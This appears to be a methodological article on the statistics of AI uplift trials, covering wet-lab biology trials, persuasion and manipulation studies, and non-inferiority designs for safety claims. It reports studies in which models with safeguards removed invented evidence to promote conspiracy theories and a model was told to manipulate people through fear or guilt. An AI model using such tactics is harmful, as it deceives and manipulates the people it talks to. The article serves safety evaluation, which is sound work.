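Analyzing only the participants with full attendance can mislead if AI affects who drops out, but there is little sign of a large distortion here. The analysis left out 12 people from the control group and 13 from the AI group, including two from each group who had succeeded at cell culture. The analysis is also somewhat relevant to safety, since a determined attacker would not skip sessions.

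But the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.025 suggests. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. Hong and colleagues also compared four tasks besides the warm-up without correcting for multiple tests, reasoning that each task measures a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125. The result for all participants as assigned should carry more weight, and it suggests a modest benefit but doesn't establish one.

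AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, with an interval from one to 11 days. The average covers the whole trial and includes people who had not succeeded by the end, so it avoids a problem in RAND's hacking trial, where the times covered only those who finished. But it describes the same people doing the same task, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Comparing success rates across tasks is harder than comparing the groups on the same task, because a low rate may reflect a lack of time as much as difficulty. Participants chose what to work on, could not start virus production until they had kept cells alive, and got access to the RNA task only at the 23rd session. The AI may have affected who reached a task as well as how well they did it. The comparison between groups is still fair because everyone who never reached a task counts as a failure.

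### Counting partial progress

When few participants complete a task, researchers can learn more from the trial by recording how far each person got. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the last step of cloning.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. If a few more people in the AI group started each task, that group could be ahead on almost every later step.

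Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving each person one score per task, the last step they reached, and fitting a model of this form:

log odds(Y ≥ k) = αₖ + β × AI

Here Y is the last step reached, αₖ reflects how hard it is to reach step k, and AI is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group. The assumption is that AI multiplies the odds of reaching each step by the same factor, e^β. The estimated probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. Because the priors were weak, these probabilities correspond roughly to one-sided p-values of 0.19 to 0.04, so they are suggestive at best.

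The early steps are also easy to pass. Participants passed the first by reporting that they had started, and on three of the tasks they passed the second by requesting materials, whether or not these were the right ones. For cloning, AI users made their first request sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the control group. Aguirre and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their hacking trial, where almost nobody finished the harder attacks and novices gained most at the beginning.

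Getting started faster matters for safety if people can manage the remaining steps with more time or a better model, but much less if a later step stops nearly everyone regardless. Active Site preregistered one intermediate milestone per task, and the results on these milestones support a more cautious conclusion than the 22 steps do. AI users did better on three of the four milestones and about the same on virus production, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

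A trial could make partial progress its main outcome, with fixed weights for the steps that matter most to an attacker, and keep complete success as a secondary outcome. This would have increased the power of Active Site's trial, which had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 on the full sequence but would have had about a 65% chance on a task that 55% of the control group could do.

### The pooled estimate

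Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in a single statistical model, in which each participant has a level of skill and each task has its own difficulty and AI effect. The model treats the five AI effects as related, which pulls the noisiest estimates towards the average.

For the core sequence, this model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. For a new task of a similar kind, it gives about 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The core sequence had only nine successes, so its estimate depends mostly on the other results and is well above the observed ratio of 0.79.

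This is a sensible way to use the data, but the estimate depends on whether AI helps with different tasks to a similar degree. The transcripts give a reason to doubt that. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The benefit in growing cells may therefore be a poor guide to the benefit in cloning, and five tasks are too few to show how much the effects vary.

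The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded. It is best read as an estimate of what is plausible. The range, from a 26% reduction to more than a doubling, is compatible with the modest uplift the paper describes but does not establish it.

### Changes during the trial

Active Site relaxed several of its criteria during and after the trial. On the second day, it let people move on from pipetting with a less accurate result because so few were passing. It lowered the amount of DNA required for cloning before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to produce the original amount. It also replaced its planned significance test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

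The researchers made all these changes before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have picked the criteria that favoured one answer. But a blind change can still alter the result by luck, especially when the result depends so much on one or two people. The researchers could show whether this happened by also reporting the number of successes under the original virus threshold.

The AI models also changed during the trial, with participants getting GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The comparison between groups is still fair, but the result is for a mixture of models, and most of the work took place before the newer ones were available.

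Keeping the same models throughout would give a clearer result, but the models may be out of date by the time the result is published. Researchers could instead give each new model to a random half of the AI group, though with 77 people in that group the comparison would be very imprecise. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, suggests in his post for METR that if decision-makers need constant evidence, a trial could keep recruiting people as new models come out. He notes that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is relatively easy.

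Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think that AI was helping them less, while control participants came to think that it would have helped them more. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI users' lower opinion to the limits of the models rather than to harder work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

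Fading novelty could also explain the loss of confidence, since people who start with high hopes are more easily disappointed. Either way, opinions are a poor measure of uplift, as METR's first trial showed. Active Site's participants lost confidence in AI even though those with access to it got somewhat further. The loss of confidence could still have affected the result if it led people to use the AI less on the later tasks.

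### Laboratory studies at Los Alamos and in the UK

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had the opposite problem. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had internet access, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1.

| | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
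|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed them within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Later test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The gap at the first attempt has a one-sided p-value of about 0.26. With groups of five, a gap must be at least four people to be significant. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the control group's score and left less room for ChatGPT to make a difference.

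The Los Alamos researchers concluded that a good task is one that almost nobody can complete without AI. Active Site's trial shows the danger in that advice, because a task that hard reveals uplift only if a fair number of people can complete it with AI. They also recommend dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, which would do more to solve the problem. In Active Site's trial, people who could not keep cells alive never got to show whether AI could help them produce a virus.

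They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a study needs at least 100 people with AI to catch a success that happens about 1% of the time. That is too few, because with 100 people there is a 37% chance of seeing no such success. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 people.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives more striking results in less detail. Non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who used only the internet, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. In Active Site's trial, the interval for the odds ratio ends at about 3, so a benefit as large as the 4.7 found on paper did not appear in the laboratory, at least with those participants and models.

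The Institute also reported that in its laboratory studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model. It gave no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked AI, so the result shows that novices can succeed but not that AI caused their success.

It added that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a strong one. Neither finding is much evidence about cause and effect, because people decide for themselves how much to use the AI.

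### Missing skill or bad advice

One explanation of the result is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually pick up by doing the work or watching someone else do it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes from Active Site's trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues that AI is removing the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones.

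That would not be very reassuring if people could avoid the physical barriers. The commentary points out that a beginner might use AI to design an experiment and then have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. No trial has yet tested this route, and we could infer little about it from Active Site's result.

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest instead that the models' advice was often wrong. They cite a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, whereas a 2026 model got both right. The results also fit this explanation. Cell culture depends heavily on careful handling, yet more than half of the control group succeeded at it. Cloning depends more on analysing sequences and choosing materials, and the AI group did no better at it than the control group.

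Both explanations may be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If practical skill was the main barrier, better chatbots will improve beginners' results only slowly. If the main barrier was bad advice, the same trial with current models could come out very differently, and the mid-2025 result is already a poor guide to their effect.

The forecasters expected slow progress. After learning the result, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat of the same size would be too small to test the 2026 forecast, because distinguishing 7% from 5% would take about 1,700 people per group.

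### What the result means for risk

Righetti considers the trial very informative because it surprised most experts and established how well beginners do without AI. He thinks it suggests that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from tests of models alone. He also says the trial makes it easier to judge what a gain of 15 points in a later trial would imply. A trial of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large.

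The forecasters changed their estimates only a little after learning the result. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median would rise to 0.7%. A small reduction seems right, because the trial is good evidence that beginners usually failed in 2025 but weak evidence about whether AI made their success more likely.

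The conditions were also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which would make the work easier. But participants had only 156 hours, could not study outside the sessions and could not ask anyone for help. A group with a year to work might have a much better chance of success, with or without AI.

A more basic objection is that beginners may be the wrong people to test. Experts know what to ask and can spot bad advice, so a model may become useful to them long before it can guide a beginner through the whole process. By the time a trial like Active Site's showed a clear effect, people with some training might already have had dangerous help for a year or more. Past attackers fit this concern, since scientists with graduate training led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI concluded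 that a US Army researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

Trials of experts seem more urgent for an early warning, while trials of beginners show how far the danger has spread. Beginners are worth testing because there are so many more of them. If one American in a million wanted to carry out such an attack, that would be more than 300 people, but probably none with a doctorate in biology. But an expert's chance of success could be thousands of times higher, and small groups can recruit the skills they lack. Beginners also matter less as long as most of them fail in a fully equipped laboratory.

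Righetti agrees that researchers should start piloting expert trials now, but warns that these will be much harder to run. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and he considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than finding money. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new. He also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, since good safeguards can take months to develop.

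Recruiting experts would at least reduce the floor effect. If 40% of them could complete a task without AI, a trial would need about 75 people per group to detect a rise to 60%, compared with 250 beginners per group to detect a doubling from 6.6%. But it would be hard to find 150 experts willing to spend weeks on the trial.

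## Persuasion trials: regression to the mean and the choice of comparison

Persuasion is much cheaper to study than the laboratory work in Active Site's trial, because participants need only a chat window and about ten minutes. One set of trials had 76,977 participants. With samples that large, the results usually depend less on chance than on which people the researchers select and what they compare the AI with.

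Developers worry that a persuasive model could help someone run a scam, spread false beliefs or sway an election. In most trials, people rate a belief from 0 to 100, talk to an AI and then rate the belief again.

### How regression to the mean works

People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next even when nothing has changed their minds. Someone who answers 80 today might usually answer 70. When researchers pick people for their extreme scores, they partly pick people whose scores happened to be extreme that day, so the group will tend to score closer to the average next time. If both sets of ratings have the same mean and spread, the formula is:

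expected second score = mean + correlation × (first score − mean)

Suppose belief in a conspiracy theory averages 40 on the scale, and the correlation between two ratings is 0.7. People picked for scoring 80 will average 40 + 0.7 × (80 − 40) = 68 the next time, a fall of 12 points without any treatment. A company that gave them a chatbot, with no control group, could report that the chatbot had reduced their belief by 15%.

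If the two measurements have different standard deviations, the multiplier is the correlation times the second standard deviation divided by the first. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* illustrates this with height. Parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 and 2.8 inches and a correlation of 0.5, so the multiplier is 0.5 × 2.8/2 = 0.7. Parents who are 70.2 inches tall, one standard deviation above average, have children who average 69.6 inches, only half a standard deviation above average.

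Regression to the mean is hard to subtract afterwards because the expected change depends on which average applies. *Scientific Misunderstanding* gives the example of a man whose expected weight change depends on whether he is compared with other men or with everyone. Likewise, a person who scores 80 would regress towards 40 as a random member of the public, but towards a much higher score as a member of a forum for believers. A control group selected in the same way solves the problem without requiring anyone to know the right average.

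### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) selected people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50, then randomly assigned the rest either to a three-round conversation in which the model argued against their theory or to a similar conversation about a neutral topic.

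| | Fall in belief after the AI argued against it | Fall after a neutral conversation | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 21.4% | 1.0% | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) |
| Second experiment | 19.4% | 2.9% | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |

People in both groups had high first scores, so regression to the mean should have affected both groups equally. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes that effect, along with anything else that would have happened anyway, such as second thoughts after writing out the evidence.

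The control groups' beliefs fell by less than 3%, so regression was small in these experiments. The researchers needed the control groups to find this out. People rated the same sentence twice in one short session and may have remembered their first answer, so the correlation between the two ratings was probably much higher than 0.7. Regression would matter more in a trial with weeks between ratings, because the correlation usually falls over time.

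Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Data from*, a later data archive labelled as a correction, still give the overall reduction as about 20%.

### Persuading people to believe them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, using 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory.

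| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The first two versions were allowed to invent evidence. In a fourth experiment, which also allowed this, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

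These experiments had no control condition with a neutral conversation. Costello and colleagues left it out because control participants in earlier work had barely changed their beliefs. The experiments therefore rely on a comparison with those earlier participants, who had been selected for strong belief rather than uncertainty.

The comparison between the two directions is still sound. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, people who heard the case for a theory ended up about 26 points further towards belief than people who heard the case against it, and regression to the mean can't explain a gap between randomly assigned groups. But without a control group, the researchers can't be sure how much of that gap came from raising belief and how much from lowering it. Participants started at an average of 55. Assuming a mean of 40 and a correlation of 0.7, the formula predicts that they would have drifted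 down to 50.5 without the AI. In that case, the AI raised belief by about 18 points and lowered it by only about 8. The drift was probably much smaller, because people had chosen theories they were unsure about and rated them twice in one sitting. But the finding that the AI was about equally persuasive in both directions depends on assuming almost no drift.

After the conversation promoting a theory, another model corrected the false claims. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, this reduced belief by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. The correction came immediately, and an attacker would be unlikely to arrange one.

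### Where randomisation doesn't help

Random assignment removes the effect of regression to the mean only from comparisons between the groups. Even a trial with a good control group can produce a misleading headline if someone quotes the change within the treatment group.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. Some of them would have switched anyway, because researchers had classed them as opponents from a single noisy rating. It is fairer to compare the 48% with the share of opponents who switched after talking to a human persuader, which was between 24% and 34% depending on the type of persuader.

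Reusing a control group, as Anthropic appears to have done in a bioweapons-planning trial, creates a similar risk if the researchers selected the old and new participants differently. People picked for low scores will tend to improve more than earlier controls who weren't.

Regression to the mean also occurs when researchers pick out the models or topics with the highest scores. Suppose they test 20 models whose true effects average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and measure each with a standard error of 2. The best result will typically be about 14 points. The correlation between two measurements of the same model is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so a repeat test of the top-scoring model would average about 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.8 points. Randomising participants between the models does not prevent this, because the researchers chose the top model by its score.

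Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the most persuasive condition with one set of data and measuring its effect with another. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* when they estimated how persuasive an AI could be with the best combination of model, training and instructions. Their algorithm predicted which conversations would be most persuasive without using those conversations' own results. The 500 conversations it ranked highest shifted attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

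The same problem arose in the 2026 study of human persuaders, when researchers looked for exceptional individuals. They held a four-round tournament with 1,154 members of the public, then retested the top tenth in new conversations so that luck in the tournament could not inflate the final result. The top tenth shifted attitudes by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for people recruited at random, though the top tenth also had more practice and better pay.

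Hackenburg and colleagues also made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, based on an average of only 13 conversations each. They used a method that pulls noisy estimates towards the group average, much as the formula above does. After this adjustment, the best person scored 9.9 points, four below the AI. Without it, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. The researchers noted that chance alone would produce about 16. That figure is too high because it would be right only if every human were exactly as persuasive as the AI, and most were clearly worse. Even so, it would not be surprising for chance to produce three such results among so many small samples.

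### Recruiting beginners with a test

Regression to the mean could distort biology and hacking trials if they recruited beginners by their low test scores. Suppose scores on a hacking test average 50, and the correlation between two attempts is 0.6. People picked for scoring 20 would average 50 − 0.6 × 30 = 32 on a second attempt. If everyone had AI for that attempt, the AI would appear to have added 12 points even if it had no effect.

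Experts picked for scoring 80 would fall to 68. The gap between experts and beginners would shrink from 60 points to 36, and it would look as if AI had helped the beginners catch up. In Meta's trial of Llama 3, novices similarly improved and experts got slightly worse. But Meta grouped people by their background rather than by their score in the first hour, so regression is probably not the reason.

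A randomised control group would show the same 12-point rise among beginners and prevent the false alarm, but the recruits would still be better than their scores suggest. A trial that describes its participants as people who score 20 is testing people who usually score about 32, which matters if the aim is to learn what complete beginners can do. Researchers can recruit by background, as Active Site did, or give a second test after recruitment and use that as the baseline.

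### More persuasive than what?

Even with a fair control group, the size of the effect a trial measures depends on what that group receives. Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025) studied 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted attitudes by about nine points compared with no persuasion, and reading a 200-word argument by the same model shifted them by 6.1 points. Compared with the text, the conversation added only 2.9 points.

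The 2026 study used human persuaders as the comparison. Its 6,923 participants had text conversations and did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the AI's advantage was:

| AI compared with | Extra change in attitude (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| A neutral chat | about 13 points |
| Random members of the public | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
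| Professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The debaters included four world champions, had prepared for weeks and could earn a £1,000 prize. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (interval −1.7 to +1.6 points). Without those limits, the AI replied almost at once with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

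Slowing the AI down helps explain why it wins, but a campaign would run it at full speed. For a safety decision, the right comparison is whatever the AI would replace. A fundraising company might use it in place of canvassers, so the comparison should be with canvassers. A scammer who can't afford staff might otherwise contact nobody, so the neutral chat is the better comparison.

In a fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. As in Anthropic's planning trials, the ratio is less certain than the difference. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead stayed at 14.7 pence, the ratio would be about 11 at the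 low end of that interval and 2.3 at the high end.

### Google DeepMind's trials of manipulation

Persuasion can be honest, so a trial that measures persuasion does not necessarily measure manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. It reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

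About a third of the participants talked to a model with instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments. One outcome was whether people who started out on the other side of the midpoint switched to the side the model or cards favoured:

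| Topic | Switched after cards | Switched after AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Investments | 35% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Health supplements | 46% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |

Akbulut and colleagues concluded that the AI was least effective on health, but they acknowledged that the health cards were unusually persuasive. More people switched after talking to the AI about health than about public policy. If the health cards had persuaded only 31% of people, as the policy cards did, the odds ratio for health would have been about 2.7, higher than the one for policy.

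The cards may have worked better because they looked like customer reviews. Or people may have switched easily whatever they saw, because they had weak opinions about invented supplements they had only just read about. A group that received no arguments would have helped to separate these explanations, and would have shown how many people cross the midpoint just because their ratings vary.

The comparison between the two AI groups is more relevant to manipulation, because it shows what the manipulative instructions added. On public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of responses with those instructions and 8.8% without them. The share of people who switched was 49% with the instructions and 46% without, which is not a significant difference. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +9 points, so the tactics may have helped somewhat, although Akbulut and colleagues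 say the result suggests that more manipulation does not necessarily bring more success. On health, significantly more people switched with the instructions (55%) than without them (41%).

Effects on behaviour were smaller. People who talked to the manipulative model about investments were more likely to stake a small bonus on their choice (62% versus 52%). Of those who talked to it about policy, 14.7% were willing to donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, compared with 12.1% of those who read the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

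### Less room to move

Attitude scales have a ceiling too, which limits how much persuasion a trial can detect. If an AI moved everyone a fifth of the way to full agreement on a 100-point scale, a person who started at 20 would rise by 16 points and a person who started at 80 would rise by four. A trial with many supporters would then show a smaller average effect than one with many opponents, even though the AI was equally persuasive in both.

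The published results fit this pattern. In the 2025 study, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people near the bottom quarter of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those near the top quarter. The researchers suggested that part of this gap might exist because people who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement. They had chosen issues with moderate public support for some of the 2025 experiments to reduce this problem.

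Limited room on the scale may also explain part of a reassuring result about conspiracy theories. When the unrestricted GPT-4o argued against a theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, and only those who started at 40 or above could fall by that much. The average starting score was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

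### How long the effect lasts

| Study | Time after the conversation | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing against conspiracy theories (2024) | 2 months | No detectable fading |
| AI on political issues (2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| AI on political issues (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Human persuaders on political issues (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 of 7.3 points |

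The conspiracy result is surprisingly durable, possibly because people rarely hear new arguments about an old conspiracy theory but keep hearing both sides of a political issue.

In the 2026 study, the interval for the AI's remaining effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the effect had probably not vanished. The AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, 14% compared with 5%. The data are too imprecise to establish this, because the interval for the humans' remaining effect reaches 1.9 points, about 26% of their original effect. The donation experiment found that neither the AI nor the canvassers had a remaining effect after four and a half months.

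Follow-ups need the control group too. If researchers recontacted only the people who had changed their minds most, those people would tend to move back towards their old views even if the real effect had not faded, because chance had exaggerated some of the original changes. Comparing the whole treatment group with the whole control group on the same date avoids this.

Fading matters more for some threats than for others. A scammer needs a belief to last only until the victim sends the money. A campaign can time its conversations for the week before an election, or repeat them. None of these studies tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

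### When a significant effect is trivial

Earlier trials were often too small to detect effects that might matter. Large persuasion trials have the opposite problem, because they can detect effects that hardly matter at all. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for the first rating, the smallest difference that a trial will detect with 80% power is about:

| People per group | Detectable difference |
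|---|---|
| 50 | 11.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 35,000 | 0.4 points |

The 2025 study tested the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to them. Giving models personal information, such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their view, increased the persuasive effect by a statistically significant 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). The effect without personalisation was 8.5 points, so tailoring made the AI only about 5% more persuasive. The narrow interval makes a large benefit from these methods of personalisation very unlikely.

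A small average effect can still matter if it is enough to change a close election or if it hides large changes in a few people. In a related US experiment, an AI argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the AI moved people by a couple of points, which was not huge but substantially more than expected from campaign adverts.

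The total effect also depends on how many people are reached. A chatbot that moves people by 13 points but reaches 1% of voters shifts the average by 0.13 points, while an advert that moves people by half a point and reaches half of all voters shifts it by 0.25. In the 2026 study, conversations about politics lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid. Few voters would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot unpaid.

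### Setting a threshold for manipulation

The paper by Akbulut and colleagues explains the methods behind the manipulation results in Google's model card and safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. It does not specify how large an effect would be dangerous, so readers can't tell from its odds ratios whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

A threshold for persuasion would have to specify who the model is compared with and when attitudes are measured, as well as the size of the effect. Suppose a developer considered a model dangerous if it shifted political attitudes by at least four points more than human persuaders did. The models in the 2026 study would have exceeded that threshold immediately after the conversation, even compared with elite debaters. Five to ten months later, their lead was 1.5 points, which would have fallen short of it.

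## Designs that can support a claim of no meaningful uplift

The persuasion trials were large enough to measure small effects, but nobody had said how large an effect would be dangerous. Most of the biology and hacking trials were too small to rule out effects that would clearly matter. To claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift, researchers need a stated limit and enough good data to show that uplift falls below it. Medical regulators have dealt with this problem for decades because they often need evidence that a drug does not cause a particular harm.

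### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary trial starts from the assumption that AI makes no difference and looks for evidence against it. If the trial is tiny, that assumption will usually survive, even if the model is dangerous. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the uplift is at least as large as the margin, M. If p_T and p_C are the success rates in the treatment and control groups:

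- **Assumption to reject:** p_T − p_C ≥ M
- **Claim to establish:** p_T − p_C < M

Researchers can claim no meaningful uplift only if the upper limit of the confidence interval for uplift is below M. A tiny trial has a wide interval, so it will usually fail this test.

Non-inferiority trials aim to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set amount. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains the method but covers only whether drugs work. A European Medicines Agency draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), also covers safety, including trials that compare a drug with no treatment to check that it does not raise the risk of a side effect too much. An uplift trial has the same structure, with an increase in the number of successful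 attackers as the side effect.

An equivalence test adds a lower limit, so the whole interval must lie between −M and +M. Safety decisions rarely need the lower limit, because a model that makes attackers less successful isn't dangerous. Suppose the margin is five percentage points:

| Interval for uplift, in points | Differs significantly from zero? | Below the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
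| −2 to 3 | No | Yes | Any uplift is smaller than the margin |
| 1 to 4 | Yes | Yes | AI helps, but by less than the margin |
| −4 to 9 | No | No | Inconclusive |
| 2 to 9 | Yes | No | AI helps, perhaps by more than the margin |
| 6 to 14 | Yes | No | AI helps by more than the margin |

Confidence intervals of −2 to 3 and −4 to 9 are both non-significant in an ordinary significance test because they include zero, but only the narrower one rules out uplift above the margin. An interval of 1 to 4 is statistically significant, even though all of it falls within the acceptable margin.

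Researchers can't turn a trial that failed to find uplift into a test of safety afterwards. The European Medicines Agency says that switching to a non-inferiority test after a trial has started is rarely acceptable, partly because researchers may choose a margin that fits the data. Active Site's upper limit of 6.9 points would be stronger evidence against a ten-point gain if the researchers had set ten points as the margin beforehand.

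### How many people it takes

If both groups have the same true success rate, p, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / M²

For a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282. With a 5% success rate in both groups and a margin of ten points:

n = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 2.927² / 0.10² ≈ 81

Halving the margin quadruples the sample:

| Rise to exclude | People per group, one-sided 5% test | One-sided 2.5% test | One-sided 0.5% test |
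|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | 100 | 141 |
| 5 points | 326 | 400 | 566 |
| 1 point | 8,100 | 10,000 | 14,100 |

A one-sided 5% test uses the upper end of a 90% interval, and a one-sided 2.5% test uses the upper end of a 95% interval. The FDA's 2016 guidance uses the 2.5% test, which is stricter.

The strictest column is relevant to the p < 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims. In an ordinary trial, that threshold can cause researchers to miss uplift, but in a non-inferiority test it makes it harder to declare a dangerous model safe.

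Few uplift trials are large enough to rule out a small uplift. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With a 5% success rate, a trial of that size could reliably rule out only increases of about 12 percentage points or more, which would more than triple the rate.

The table also assumes that the AI has no effect. If it raises success from 5% to 7%, the true uplift is two points, which is only three points below a five-point margin. Showing that the uplift is below the margin then takes about 1,070 people per group instead of 326. Developers who expect a small uplift would need the larger sample.

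When successes are rare, the formula is only a guide. In a trial with 81 people per group and a 5% success rate, researchers would expect about four successes in each group, so they should simulate the trial with the exact method they plan to use.

### Absolute and relative margins

Researchers can set the margin as a number of percentage points or as a ratio. The choice makes an enormous difference to the sample size, as these approximate figures for a one-sided 5% test with 90% power show:

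| Success rate in both groups | People per group to exclude a 5-point rise | To exclude a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 3,530 |
| 5% | 326 | 680 |
| 20% | 1,100 | 143 |

An absolute margin is easiest to satisfy when almost everyone fails. If 1% of people succeed without AI, a five-point margin would allow an almost sixfold increase. A developer could therefore pass easily by combining an absolute margin with a very hard task. With a relative margin, a developer would instead have reason to choose an easy task, because it needs fewer participants and because a high control score limits how large the ratio can be, as in Anthropic's planning trials.

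Absolute differences are closer to what matters, the number of extra attacks, which depends on how many people attempt one and how much AI adds to each person's chance of success. But a trial task is usually much easier than a real attack. Suppose AI raises the pass rate on the task from 5% to 10%, and one person in 10,000 could complete an attack without it. The five-point gain can't carry over directly to real attacks, but the doubling might. The FDA notes that relative measures may be more stable than absolute ones when background rates differ between populations.

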